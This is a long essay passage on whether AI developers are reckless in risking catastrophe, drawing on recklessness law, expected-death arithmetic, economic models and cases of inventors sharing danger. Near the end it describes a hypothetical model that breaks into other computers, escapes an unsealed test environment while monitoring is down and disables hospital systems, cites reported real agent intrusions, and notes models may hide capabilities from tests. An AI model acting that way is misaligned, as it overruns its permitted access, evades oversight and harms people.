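Americans seem wary of AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, half said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and about one in ten said it made them more excited than concerned. Respondents could also say they felt both equally. In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. About 80% preferred to keep the rules, and about 9% preferred speed.

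The wording of the two questions limits what we can conclude. People who worry about AI in daily life may be thinking about their jobs or their children's homework, and data security has little to do with extinction. Neither question included a probability of catastrophe or covered what benefits would make that risk acceptable. Someone could favour safety rules and still accept the invented company's gamble, or use a chatbot every day and reject it. Still, the answers make it difficult for an American company to claim that the public has agreed to AI being developed as fast as possible.

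A vote would be better than a survey, because it follows a public debate and the voters have to live with the result. Democracies often impose risks on people who voted against taking them, for instance when they raise a speed limit. But Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, and they can't consent on behalf of everybody else. The farmer has no vote in the country where the company is based. A majority also can't authorise everything. For example, a vote by his 10,000 neighbours wouldn't by itself justify sending in Hansson's repairman.

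If no form of consent is available, the company has to rely on benefits alone to justify the risk. It then has more reason to keep the risk as low as it can, because the people in danger never had the chance to refuse.

### What would be lost by being careful?

The company can't count every benefit of its system when it defends the risk. Simons treats negligence as a choice between taking a risk and taking a precaution. A benefit counts against the precaution only if the precaution would deprive people of it. If Amy could reach the hospital in time at a safe speed, her child's life would be a good reason to drive there but not to speed.

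Suppose the invented company could spend six more weeks on testing. If the system would prevent 25 million deaths a year, and there is a 50% chance that it will work, a six-week delay costs about 1.4 million expected lives. That is a terrible loss. But since the catastrophe would kill five billion people, the testing would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the risk by just 0.03 percentage points, from 5% to 4.97%. It makes no difference whether the cures will then go on saving lives for ten years or forty, because patients will receive them either way. (How far such sums can be trusted when the probabilities are small is a separate question.)

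People who are already dying, like the woman with the fatal disease, lose the most from a delay. She deserves a better answer than "it's only six weeks." The company can tell her that it is protecting far more people than it fails to save, including others who are just as ill, but only if the delay makes people safer.

The company's other losses count for much less. If it loses customers to a competitor during the six weeks, the competitor gains most of what the company loses. And if a rival would have built the system anyway, the company can claim credit only for the difference it makes to when the cures arrive and how safely.

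### Who gets the money?

In Hansson's view, whether an exchange is fair depends partly on how the gains are divided. The main AI developers have different arrangements for dividing them. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are ordinary companies run for their shareholders.

OpenAI started as a non-profit. When it began taking outside investment in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in and promised anything above that to the non-profit. OpenAI dropped the limit in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit kept control and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

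Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

Public benefit status requires directors to consider people other than shareholders, but it doesn't give those people any of the profits. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so the farmer can't sue either company for neglecting him.

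The OpenAI non-profit's stake could pay for a great deal of medical research, and so could the Anthropic founders' gifts. But the people in danger don't decide how to spend the money, and they can't insist on a share of it. These arrangements can also create an incentive to hurry, because a charity that owns a quarter of a company gets richer when the company does, like any other shareholder.

But profits are only part of the gains. If a company sells a $100 cure to someone who would otherwise have died, the patient gains far more than the shareholders. Even a company with no charitable purpose could do a great deal of good this way, provided the people it endangers can get the cure and afford it. For the farmer, the company's prices and the distance to the nearest clinic probably matter more than who owns the shares.

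## How large must a risk be, and how should a small chance of catastrophe be weighed?

A 3% chance of being killed would worry anybody, but most risks that people impose on one another are much smaller. Every car journey carries some chance of killing a pedestrian, and a cautious AI developer may believe that its next system has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. The developer knows about that risk, but it may seem too small for taking it to be reckless.

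### What "substantial" adds to "unjustifiable"

Under the *Model Penal Code*, recklessness requires a risk that is both substantial and unjustifiable. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient takes a substantial risk for a good reason. Someone who drops a paper plane from a motorway bridge to startle a driver has no good reason, but the chance of a crash may be too small to count as substantial.

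According to Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, a defendant has to realise that the risk is substantial but not that it is unjustifiable. Simons says "substantial" could mean a fixed minimum probability, such as 5%, whatever the harm. A shopkeeper would then be reckless about selling alcohol to a minor only if he saw at least a 5% chance that the customer was under age, and the same minimum would apply to the risk of killing someone. Or the minimum could fall as the harm gets worse, so that a 1% risk of death is substantial but a 1% risk of a broken arm is not.

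The Code's drafters didn't settle the matter, though they acknowledged in a footnote that a smaller risk might be enough if there was no pretence of a justification for it. Colorado's highest court chose the sliding minimum in *People v. Hall* (2000). It gave the example of someone who points a revolver with one bullet at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is at most one in six, but the risk is substantial because the harm is so great.

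A fixed minimum level of risk would favor people who notice a danger but dismiss it as tiny. Simons mentions a New York man who said he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab him in the chest without hurting him. He drove three knives and a hatchet into the victim, who died. The state's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him of negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter. A Texas court, however, upheld a reckless manslaughter conviction for a defendant who had tried to draw a loaded gun faster than the victim could flip open a knife. The court apparently didn't care whether the defendant had thought the risk was minimal.

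Under a 5% minimum, a developer who admits to a 0.01% chance of killing everybody would be negligent rather than reckless, even though that chance amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. A company could also divide a dangerous project into a hundred launches with a 0.1% risk each. The combined risk would be nearly 10%, but no single launch would reach the minimum. The sliding minimum is much more sensible for harms of this size.

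### Possible and probable harm

The English test for recklessness in *R v G* sets no minimum size of risk. The Law Commission said in 1978 that the law didn't need to specify one. The requirement that taking the risk be unreasonable already excludes most trivial risks.

Australian jurisdictions differ on how likely the foreseen harm must be, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions* shows. In Victoria, a person is reckless only if they foresee that harm is probable. "Probable" means likely, although the Commission's *Definitions of recklessness* warns against treating it as a chance of more than 50%. In New South Wales, foreseeing that harm is possible is enough for most offences against the person, but reckless murder requires foresight of probable death. Federal law uses the phrase "substantial risk", which an official guide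 suggests the drafters chose for its "irreducible indeterminacy of meaning".

So if the hypothetical company's 5% risk is unreasonable, the company could be reckless under New South Wales law, at least for offences short of murder, but probably not under Victorian law.

The High Court of Australia has also linked how large a risk must be to the value of the conduct. According to the Victorian commission's main report, the court held in *Aubrey* (2017) that a bare possibility of harm is enough for recklessness if an act has no social utility. One of the court's examples was ripping out a gas meter to steal the money inside, as the thief in *Cunningham* did. If the act has even slight social utility, there must be a "real possibility" of harm. Building AI systems clearly has some social utility. A 5% chance of harm is surely a real possibility, but it is hard to say whether a one-in-a-million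 chance is.

### Should there be a minimum at all?

Alexander and Ferzan would abolish the minimum risk required for recklessness, because someone can show insufficient concern by taking even a tiny risk for a bad reason. Alexander imagines a Russian roulette machine with an extremely low chance of killing its victim. If its owner uses it on an unwilling stranger for fun, it is no defence that the stranger would almost certainly survive.

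The best argument for keeping a minimum level of risk is an example Simons gives on behalf of an "unfriendly critic" of Alexander and Ferzan. A man called Franklin walks through a crowd instead of staying at home only because he hopes somebody will bump into him and get hurt. Nothing justifies even this small risk, so without a minimum his walk would be a crime. With a minimum, people also know which risks they can safely ignore, and prosecutors have less reason to search everyday life for bad motives.

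Simons would still drop the minimum, or at least make an exception for people with especially bad reasons, though he accepts that this might make the definition less precise. An exception seems better than dropping the minimum entirely. If the minimum were lower for worse harms, and lower still for people with no decent reason, courts could ignore Franklin and still convict the owner of the machine. A developer that risked eight billion lives could not escape conviction by pointing out that the odds were low.

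### Counting expected deaths

To decide whether a small risk is justified, we need some way of comparing it with the cost of avoiding it. The American judge Learned Hand proposed one for negligence cases in 1947. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. A person should take the precaution if

B < P × L

The burden includes any benefits people lose because of the precaution. We can use the same formula for a risk that somebody has noticed.

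Suppose a precaution would remove a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. P × L is then 8,000 lives. Häggström (2025) does the same calculation in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* and calls the result "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". If each life is worth $10 million, a typical American figure, the precaution would be worth taking at a price of up to $80 billion.

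Putting a price on lives has some ugly consequences. Simons (2007) notes in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Tradeoffs* that the judge Richard Posner admitted his version of this approach would let people drive faster in poor neighbourhoods, where accident victims earn less. It is better to compare lives with lives where we can.

With AI, both going ahead and delaying can lead to deaths, as in the invented company's choice about six more weeks of testing. On the same figures, a precaution that removed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth a delay of less than six hours, while one that removed the company's whole 5% risk would be worth a delay of twenty years.

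Contractualists point out that small benefits are harder to add up. Simons discusses a television technician who is trapped under fallen equipment and can be rescued only by interrupting a World Cup match for a billion viewers. We ought to rescue him. But most people also accept fast roads, although lower speed limits would save lives and mainly cause inconvenience. This disagreement matters less when the company compares deaths from a catastrophe with deaths from disease than it would if the company also relied on small benefits, such as slightly quicker emails for a billion people, to justify the risk.

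Companies also have a reason not to do these calculations. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors were more likely to impose punitive damages on a company that had studied the costs and benefits of a precaution than on one that hadn't, even when only the first company's decision was reasonable. If juries treated AI developers the same way, developers that never estimated how many people they might kill would be less likely to face punitive damages.

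### How much risk is economic growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) models how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. He starts with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long people should keep it running.

For an average American, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for one more year adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing everything. The gain outweighs the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, extra money does them less good, so life becomes more valuable relative to consumption and they should eventually switch the AI off.

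When people should stop depends on how fast extra money loses its value, which Jones represents by γ. Let c be consumption, with today's level set at 1. If γ is 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c times consumption. This reaches ten only when people are 55 times richer, so they should stop after 40 years, having taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 times consumption. This reaches ten when people are 57% richer, so they should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% chance of extinction.

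If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% chance of extinction each year, the risk is justified only while a year of life is worth less than five times consumption. That value is already six times consumption, so people should never switch the AI on.

In the second version of the model, people take the whole risk at once. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. Jones's extreme case is an AI that immediately makes everybody infinitely rich.

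| What the AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite wealth | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite wealth and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, money can improve a person's life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer life can justify a larger risk because, as Jones puts it, it is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

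The invented company might cite these figures in its defence. Its 5% risk is slightly above the 4.9% limit for growth alone if γ is 2, but well below the 29% limit if AI also halves the death rate. Saving 25 million lives a year would come close to that, since it would prevent about 40% of all deaths. However, Jones assumes that the benefits are certain as long as nobody is killed. If there is only a 50% chance of getting them, the 29% limit falls to about 17%, and the 4.9% limit to about 2.5%. He also assumes that the lower death rate lasts for ever, while the company's cures might save lives for only ten years.

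Jones admits that he leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has reduced the danger. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added pauses to the model. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code, and correcting it revealed worthwhile pauses that the original had missed. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although he recognises that many people would disagree.

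He also considers giving future generations more weight, which can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If γ is 3 and AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 27% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. But this calculation compares having the AI with never having it, and most future generations would still get the cures if people waited for a safer route.

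The model does not account for consent, because one imaginary planner decides for everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that people's ordinary attitudes to consumption may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. It also warns that the decision may fall to a few people who are unusually comfortable with risk.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom became famous partly for warning that AI could cause human extinction, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

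His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everybody's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as

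(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The invented company promises a much smaller average gain than that. Suppose each patient it saves gains 20 years, while each victim of a catastrophe loses 40. The expected gain from forty years of cures is then 10 billion years of life, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe. Counting years instead of lives therefore removes the comfortable margin the company seemed to have.

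Bostrom also considers how long to wait for AI to become safer. People should wait longest when safety improves at a middling pace, because a long wait is unnecessary if it improves quickly and has little point if it hardly improves. The best delay in his models is usually between a few months and several years. He thinks researchers could learn most from studying the finished system, so he often favours developing it quickly and then pausing before full deployment. A developer that relied on his argument for speed would also have to accept the pause.

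*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deals only with the interests of people who already exist. In a note posted with the paper, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the risk to humanity's future as well, but might never do so. He also says the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström worries that readers will remember Bostrom's numbers even if Bostrom disowns a reckless recommendation. He also objects that living people care about future generations, and that hardly anyone would accept a 95% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, or even a 1% chance, in exchange for the chance to live a thousand years. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom's later models allow for some of this caution.

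Häggström's most serious complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Nobody could opt out of the risks of AI development, although a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström doesn't think everyone on Earth should have a veto, but he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree.

In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the website LessWrong, one commenter defended considering only existing people as a way to study one part of a complicated moral question at a time. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a developer has to weigh all the relevant considerations when deciding what to do, so it can't treat 97% as an acceptable risk.

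### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

We got 8,000 expected deaths by multiplying a very small number by a very large one. Many philosophers distrust such calculations because they can support almost any conclusion. Bostrom has conservatively estimated that 10 million billion people could yet live on Earth. If we include them, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 10 billion expected lives lost. Häggström notes that if we also include people who might one day settle other galaxies, even a chance of one in a million trillion trillion can mean trillions of expected lives lost. By that reasoning, crossing the street would be hard to justify, since it always carries some minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in a world war.

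One solution, defended by the philosopher Bradley Monton, is to treat very small chances as zero, however much is at stake. People already do roughly this in everyday life. But any cut-off will look arbitrary, and a thousand companies that each ignored a risk just below it could together impose a risk far above it. Petra Kosonen has argued that people who round small probabilities down to zero can also be exploited through a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

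The opposite view, which philosophers call "fanaticism", is that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than a certainty of something modest. Hayden Wilkinson defends it because the alternatives have problems too. Suppose you would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99% chance of saving a thousand, and would give that up for a 98% chance of saving a million. Each trade looks sensible, but if you keep making similar ones, you will end up with almost no chance of saving anybody. To avoid fanaticism, you have to refuse one of the trades, and it is hard to say which.

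A more practical objection is that nobody can estimate tiny probabilities well enough to multiply them. If an engineer calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having misunderstood the problem, most of the danger may come from her misunderstanding, which her calculation doesn't cover. If a developer's estimate of one in a million could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, the expected deaths could be anywhere from eight to eight million.

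Häggström would give the 8,000 expected deaths serious weight, but he isn't prepared to say that they alone make the risk wrong.

These objections apply to speculative benefits too. A developer might say that launching this year has a one-in-a-billion chance of securing the future for Bostrom's 10 million billion people. It could then claim ten million expected lives, far more than the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. But if the developer may ignore that chance of extinction because it is so small, it must also ignore the benefit, which is a thousand times less likely. It also has no better way to estimate the chance of the benefit than the chance of extinction.

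The objections don't help a company that believes its work carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. If a 5% chance were small enough to ignore, people could fire a twenty-chamber revolver with one loaded chamber at their neighbours. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would consider that chance too small to worry about. The company's estimate may be unreliable, but that doesn't make the danger smaller. If it thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%, the average is still 5%.

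### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced a similar choice. They considered whether a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. Most thought it very unlikely. Three of them investigated and agreed, but they wrote in their report that the argument was complicated, that it lacked a good experimental basis, and that further work was "highly desirable". The project exploded its first bomb in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but Häggström stresses that the people in charge didn't know this at the time.

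The report he cites dates from 1946, however, so its final sentence doesn't show exactly how confident they were before the test.

According to a later account, the physicist Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have called off the work if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that chance comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Even if Compton never used such a limit, it shows how extreme the invented company's gamble is, because a 5% chance is more than 16,000 times greater.

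Häggström compares the physicists' report with one that OpenAI published when it released GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI thought the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources without human help, but said that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". This closely resembles the physicists' conclusion, though many papers on harmless subjects also end by calling for more research. AI is also harder to assess. Once physicists understood why the air wouldn't burn, they could rely on the same explanation in later tests, whereas AI developers have to reassess the risk with each more capable model. Häggström doubts that their tests are reliable, since they can't cover every situation and a model may hide what it can do.

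He therefore thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. He doesn't say how small, but he believes the present risk is at least 10%, which he considers far too high. In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development causes extinction, because humanity faces other dangers that AI might help it survive. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter".

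Häggström warns against applying a figure like this to each new model because the risks accumulate, as they would if every company could take a 5% gamble. To keep the total risk from 35 releases below 2%, developers would have to keep the average below 0.06% per release and share that allowance with all their competitors.

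## Does sharing the danger make risk-taking less reckless?

An AI developer's leaders couldn't escape the worst catastrophes. In the invented case, the company's founder and his children would face much the same 3% chance of being killed as anyone else. He could fairly say that people don't risk their own children's lives unless they believe the risk is worth taking. He could add that he can hardly think strangers' lives matter little if he is treating them exactly as he treats his family's.

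Critics of the industry find the same fact puzzling. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tries to explain why people would build something so dangerous when "If everyone dies, they die too."

The founder claims that his willingness to face the danger is evidence that he sincerely thinks it is small, or worth facing. He also claims that by facing it he gives other people's lives as much weight as his own. But he could be sincere and still give their lives too little weight.

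### Inventors who trusted their inventions

If a man says the ice will hold and then walks out on it, he probably believes what he said. Someone who honestly sees no danger can't be reckless about it, but his confidence doesn't make the ice safer.

Max Valier, an Austrian who had built a rocket car, a rocket train and a rocket plane by 1929, died the next year when one of his experimental engines exploded. His apprentice went on to develop better precautions. The statistician Ronald Fisher disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, smoked himself, and died of colon cancer. Smokers get that disease 39% more often than non-smokers, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, so there is roughly a 28% chance that smoking was responsible. (That assumes the link is causal, an assumption Fisher might have challenged.)

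Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol at General Motors in the 1920s, is a less innocent example. In 1923 he took a long holiday to recover from lead poisoning. The following year, after workers making the additive had died, he held a press conference at which he poured it over his hands, breathed its vapour for a minute and said he could do this every day. *Making Sense of the Death Race* counts him among the inventors who fooled themselves, but he already knew from his own illness that lead was dangerous. He also shared very little of the danger. A minute at a press conference is nothing like months in the factory, or a childhood beside a busy road. (People often say that one of Midgley's inventions killed him, because he strangled in the ropes and pulleys he had designed to lift himself out of bed after polio. The coroner ruled it suicide, so his death is poor evidence of overconfidence.)

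Stockton Rush shared the danger his passengers faced. He ran OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, and he was piloting its submersible when it imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard. He had also lent the company his own money to keep it going, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). He had boasted that sensors would give ample warning if the hull started making noises again after falling quiet. The hull did so in 2022, but the company kept diving without properly inspecting it.

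Rush presumably didn't expect to die. But the investigators concluded that he had misled passengers about testing and exaggerated the number of test dives, so a person can trust an invention with his own life and still deceive others about its safety. If he had lived, they would have recommended referring him for possible prosecution over the other four deaths. They called him negligent, which can be enough under the American statute on deaths aboard ships. They also found that he ignored safety warnings (Michigan Public, 2025). If he understood those warnings and believed them even partly, "reckless" would be the better word.

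Founders are also a biased sample. Suppose twenty engineers study a design that carries a 5% risk, and their honest estimates range from 0.1% to 20%. The few who start a company to build it will probably come from the low end. They may all be willing to share the danger, but their willingness is weaker evidence about the risk than that of engineers picked at random.

### When staying at home is no safer

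The evidence is harder to interpret for AI, because several leaders don't say that the danger is small. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." His willingness to work on AI can't show that he thinks the risk is low, though it might show that he thinks the risk is worth taking.

There is another explanation, however. An engineer at OpenAI may believe that if she resigned, her company or a rival would build the same system anyway. Suppose she thinks everyone faces a 20% risk whether she works there or not. She makes herself no less safe by taking the job, and she gets the salary, so we can't infer that she considers a 20% risk acceptable. (If she is right that her work makes no difference, she isn't adding to anyone else's risk either. But thousands of colleagues may be telling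 themselves the same thing.)

Elon Musk explained his decision to develop AI partly by saying in 2025 that it was coming whether he built it or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought the result would most likely be good for humanity, but said that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

*Making Sense of the Death Race* treats this kind of reasoning as only part of the explanation. It also offers the guess that some executives accept the arguments about extinction without really feeling that they and their friends might die. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, the executives' own danger does little to restrain them, and it would be a mistake to assume they have weighed it carefully.

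Duff saw the danger to the sailor Faulkner's own life as a sign that he wasn't indifferent to the risk. That reasoning doesn't carry over easily to the founder, who has noticed the danger and put a number on it. Faulkner was absorbed in stealing rum, and the danger to himself makes it more believable that he had overlooked the risk.

### Children in the back seat

Suppose the driver who is late for lunch has his two daughters in the back as he speeds toward the parked van. Hardly anyone would think better of him for it. He may adore them, but having them in the car makes anyone behind the van no safer, and he is now risking their lives for his lunch too.

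He might say that he treats the pedestrian no worse than his own children. Even if he does, that isn't enough, because he could be giving too little weight to everyone's safety. The weight the pedestrian's safety merits doesn't depend on how much he gives to his own or his family's.

A man who no longer cares whether he lives after his marriage ends might drive home through town at a hundred miles an hour, not hoping to crash but not minding much if he does. He values the life of a pedestrian he could hit exactly as much as his own, which is very little. But she still wants to live, and his despair gives him no right to decide how much risk she should face. Severe depression may partly excuse him, but the risk to his own life does not.

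Engineers can't lower their safety standards just because they use what they build. They generally design a bridge to have less than a one-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*. A bridge with a 5% chance of collapsing would not be acceptable just because its designer drove across it every morning with his family.

### Revolvers and racing cars

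Darla never turned the revolver on herself. If she had gone first, she would have shared the danger with Abe. American courts have dealt with real cases of this kind.

In 1945, James Malone, who was 17, suggested a game of "Russian Poker" to his friend William Long, who was 13. Players take turns to put a revolver with one cartridge to their own heads. Long told him to go ahead, but Malone held the gun against Long's side, pulled the trigger three times and fatally wounded him. In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld his conviction for second-degree murder. The judges put the chance of the gun firing at 60% or more, since he had pulled the trigger three times and the gun had five chambers, and held that such gross recklessness amounted to malice. They recorded Long's agreement but gave it no weight in their reasoning, and Malone had not shared the danger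 on the turn that killed his friend.

In *Commonwealth v. Atencio* (1963), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter convictions of two men who had shared the danger that killed a third. James Atencio and James Marshall spent a Sunday drinking wine in Stewart Britch's room in a Boston rooming house, and the conversation turned to Russian roulette. Marshall spun the revolver, put it to his own head and pulled the trigger. Atencio did the same. Britch then took his turn and died.

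The main issue was causation, since nobody disputed the definition of recklessness. The defendants argued that each man had played separately, so they hadn't caused Britch's death. The court replied that a jury could find "mutual encouragement in a joint enterprise". The judges assumed that Britch's voluntary act would defeat a civil suit by his estate, but held that it didn't bar a prosecution, because the state had its own interest in preventing his death. The two men had taken the same chance as Britch, which counted against them because they had encouraged him by playing.

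*Commonwealth v. Root* (1961) reached the opposite result. Root accepted another driver's challenge to a race on a country highway, and they drove at 70 to 90 miles per hour where the limit was 50. As the road narrowed toward a bridge, his rival swerved out to overtake and drove head-on into a truck. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed Root's conviction for involuntary manslaughter, but only because the rival's choice to overtake meant that Root's driving wasn't a direct enough cause of the death. The court didn't rely on the rival's consent to the risk, and it said Root's recklessness was "obviously present". One judge dissented, arguing that the rival's manoeuvre was a normal and foreseeable response to the race.

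Later courts disagreed about the deaths of willing participants in a race. In *State v. Petersen* (1974), Oregon's highest court reversed a driver's manslaughter conviction for the death of his rival's passenger, reasoning that the law shouldn't cover a victim who was "a knowing and voluntary participant" in the recklessness. In *State v. McFadden* (1982), the Supreme Court of Iowa rejected both that approach and the causation test in *Root*. McFadden's opponent had lost control at about 80 miles per hour and hit an oncoming car, killing himself and Faith Ellis, a six-year-old passenger in that car. The court upheld McFadden's convictions for both deaths, although his car had touched neither of the others.

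Oregon's courts have since become stricter too. Quimbee's *State v. Murray* describes an employer, Murray, who test-drove a converted car at about 90 miles per hour over the limit while an employee beside him monitored its performance. He hit a power pole, seriously injuring the employee. According to OregonLaws' *Assault in the third degree*, the court held in 2007 that a victim's participation doesn't excuse a defendant whose recklessness directly causes the injury. Murray conceded at trial that he had been reckless, even though he had shared the danger.

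None of these courts considered a defendant less reckless because he had also endangered himself. Racers who escaped conviction did so because of something the victim had done. The Massachusetts judges said there was "no difficulty" in holding racing drivers responsible when they kill a third person. The public hasn't agreed to join a race between AI developers, so most people are in Faith Ellis's position.

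### The same danger, a different bargain

The founder and the farmer who lives two days from a clinic each face a 3% chance of dying, but only the founder chose that risk. He sees the test results and can call off the launch if he becomes too afraid, while the farmer may not even know that a launch is planned.

Their rewards also differ greatly. At the typical American figure of $10 million per life, fair compensation for a 3% chance of death is about $300,000. (People would probably demand much more, since economists derive the figure from far smaller risks.) An engineer with a seven-figure salary could therefore think herself fairly paid for the danger. The founder may get billions, power over a transformed economy and a place in history, while the farmer gets nothing unless the cures reach him.

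Age matters too. A 60-year-old founder with 25 years left loses nine months of expected life from a 3% risk, while a five-year-old with 75 years left loses more than two years. The founder also has more reason to hurry. If the company waited ten years to make its system safer, the cures might come too late for him, but the child would be 15 and probably still healthy.

People also differ in temperament. Someone who finds a safe life dull may accept a risk that would horrify most people, and people like that are more likely to found companies. Others may not regard human extinction as much of a loss. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed us all and became the next form of intelligent life. Anyone who thinks it wouldn't be so bad would still die, but would lose less of what he cares about than most people would.

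The danger isn't always shared. If the company's model helps thieves empty pensioners' bank accounts, the founder will hardly be affected. In an engineered pandemic, a rich founder with his own doctor and a remote house would have a better chance of surviving than a nurse in a crowded city. The argument from shared danger applies only to disasters that the founder's money can't protect him from.

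### What it does rule out

The founder can still fairly reply that he would die with everyone else, so he isn't keeping himself safe while endangering other people. A factory manager who suspects that a chemical tank may leak, quietly moves his family fifty miles away and keeps the plant running deserves more blame than a manager who takes the same risk but lives next door. By moving his family, the first manager showed that he thought the danger too great for them, yet he left other people exposed to it.

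Even this depends on his circumstances. Suppose he has a disease that is 90% likely to kill him within a few years, and the launch offers him a 50% chance of a cure. Launching cuts his own chance of dying soon to below 50%, but raises the risk for everyone who is healthy. Although he would die in the same catastrophe as they would, he is making himself safer at their expense.

If he has no such private stake, how much blame the shared danger removes depends on the theory of recklessness. On Alexander and Ferzan's account, it removes none directly, because a risk to himself is neither a risk to others nor a reason for imposing one. A theory based on regard for others can give it more weight, as a sign that he isn't treating outsiders as expendable. The shared danger also gives him a strong motive to be careful, but if he acts on it, his precautions will already have lowered the risk he has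 to justify, so they shouldn't be counted again in his favor.

A founder who shares the danger deserves less blame than one who has built himself a shelter, and perhaps much less if he would have refused to launch had he been safe in one himself. But he has only avoided an additional wrong, and he is still to blame for imposing a 5% risk on everyone else if the benefits don't justify it.

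## Can a company be reckless when no employee knows the whole risk?

In a large company, several people may each know one of the facts that together reveal a danger, without ever sharing them with each other. It is then hard to say who, if anyone, was aware of the risk.

Suppose the invented company is finishing its tests before a launch. An evaluator has found that the model breaks into other computers when it gets stuck on a hard task. An engineer knows that the test environment leaks, because a connection to the internet that should be closed is still open. A manager knows that the monitoring software is off until Monday, because an update keeps crashing it. The chief executive knows only the launch date. Over the weekend the model gets out and shuts down the computers of several hospitals, and a hundred patients die. (The disaster is smaller than usual so that there is still a court to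 try the company.)

Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 5% when all three faults are present. Each employee knows about one fault and thinks there is only a 1% chance of each of the others, so each puts the risk at 5% × 1% × 1%, or one in 200,000. None of them knows they are taking a 5% risk, which nobody could justify just to avoid postponing a launch for a few days.

Something similar has happened with less serious results. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions it hadn't noticed. They came from environments that were unsealed "due to a misunderstanding".

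### Whose mind counts as the company's?

English courts traditionally looked for a guilty person near the top of the company. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). A poster in a Tesco store advertised washing powder at 2s. 11d., but a pensioner could find only packets at 3s. 11d. An assistant had run out of the discounted packets the night before, put out ordinary ones and not told the store manager. The manager wrote "all special offers O.K." in his daily record without checking the shelf.

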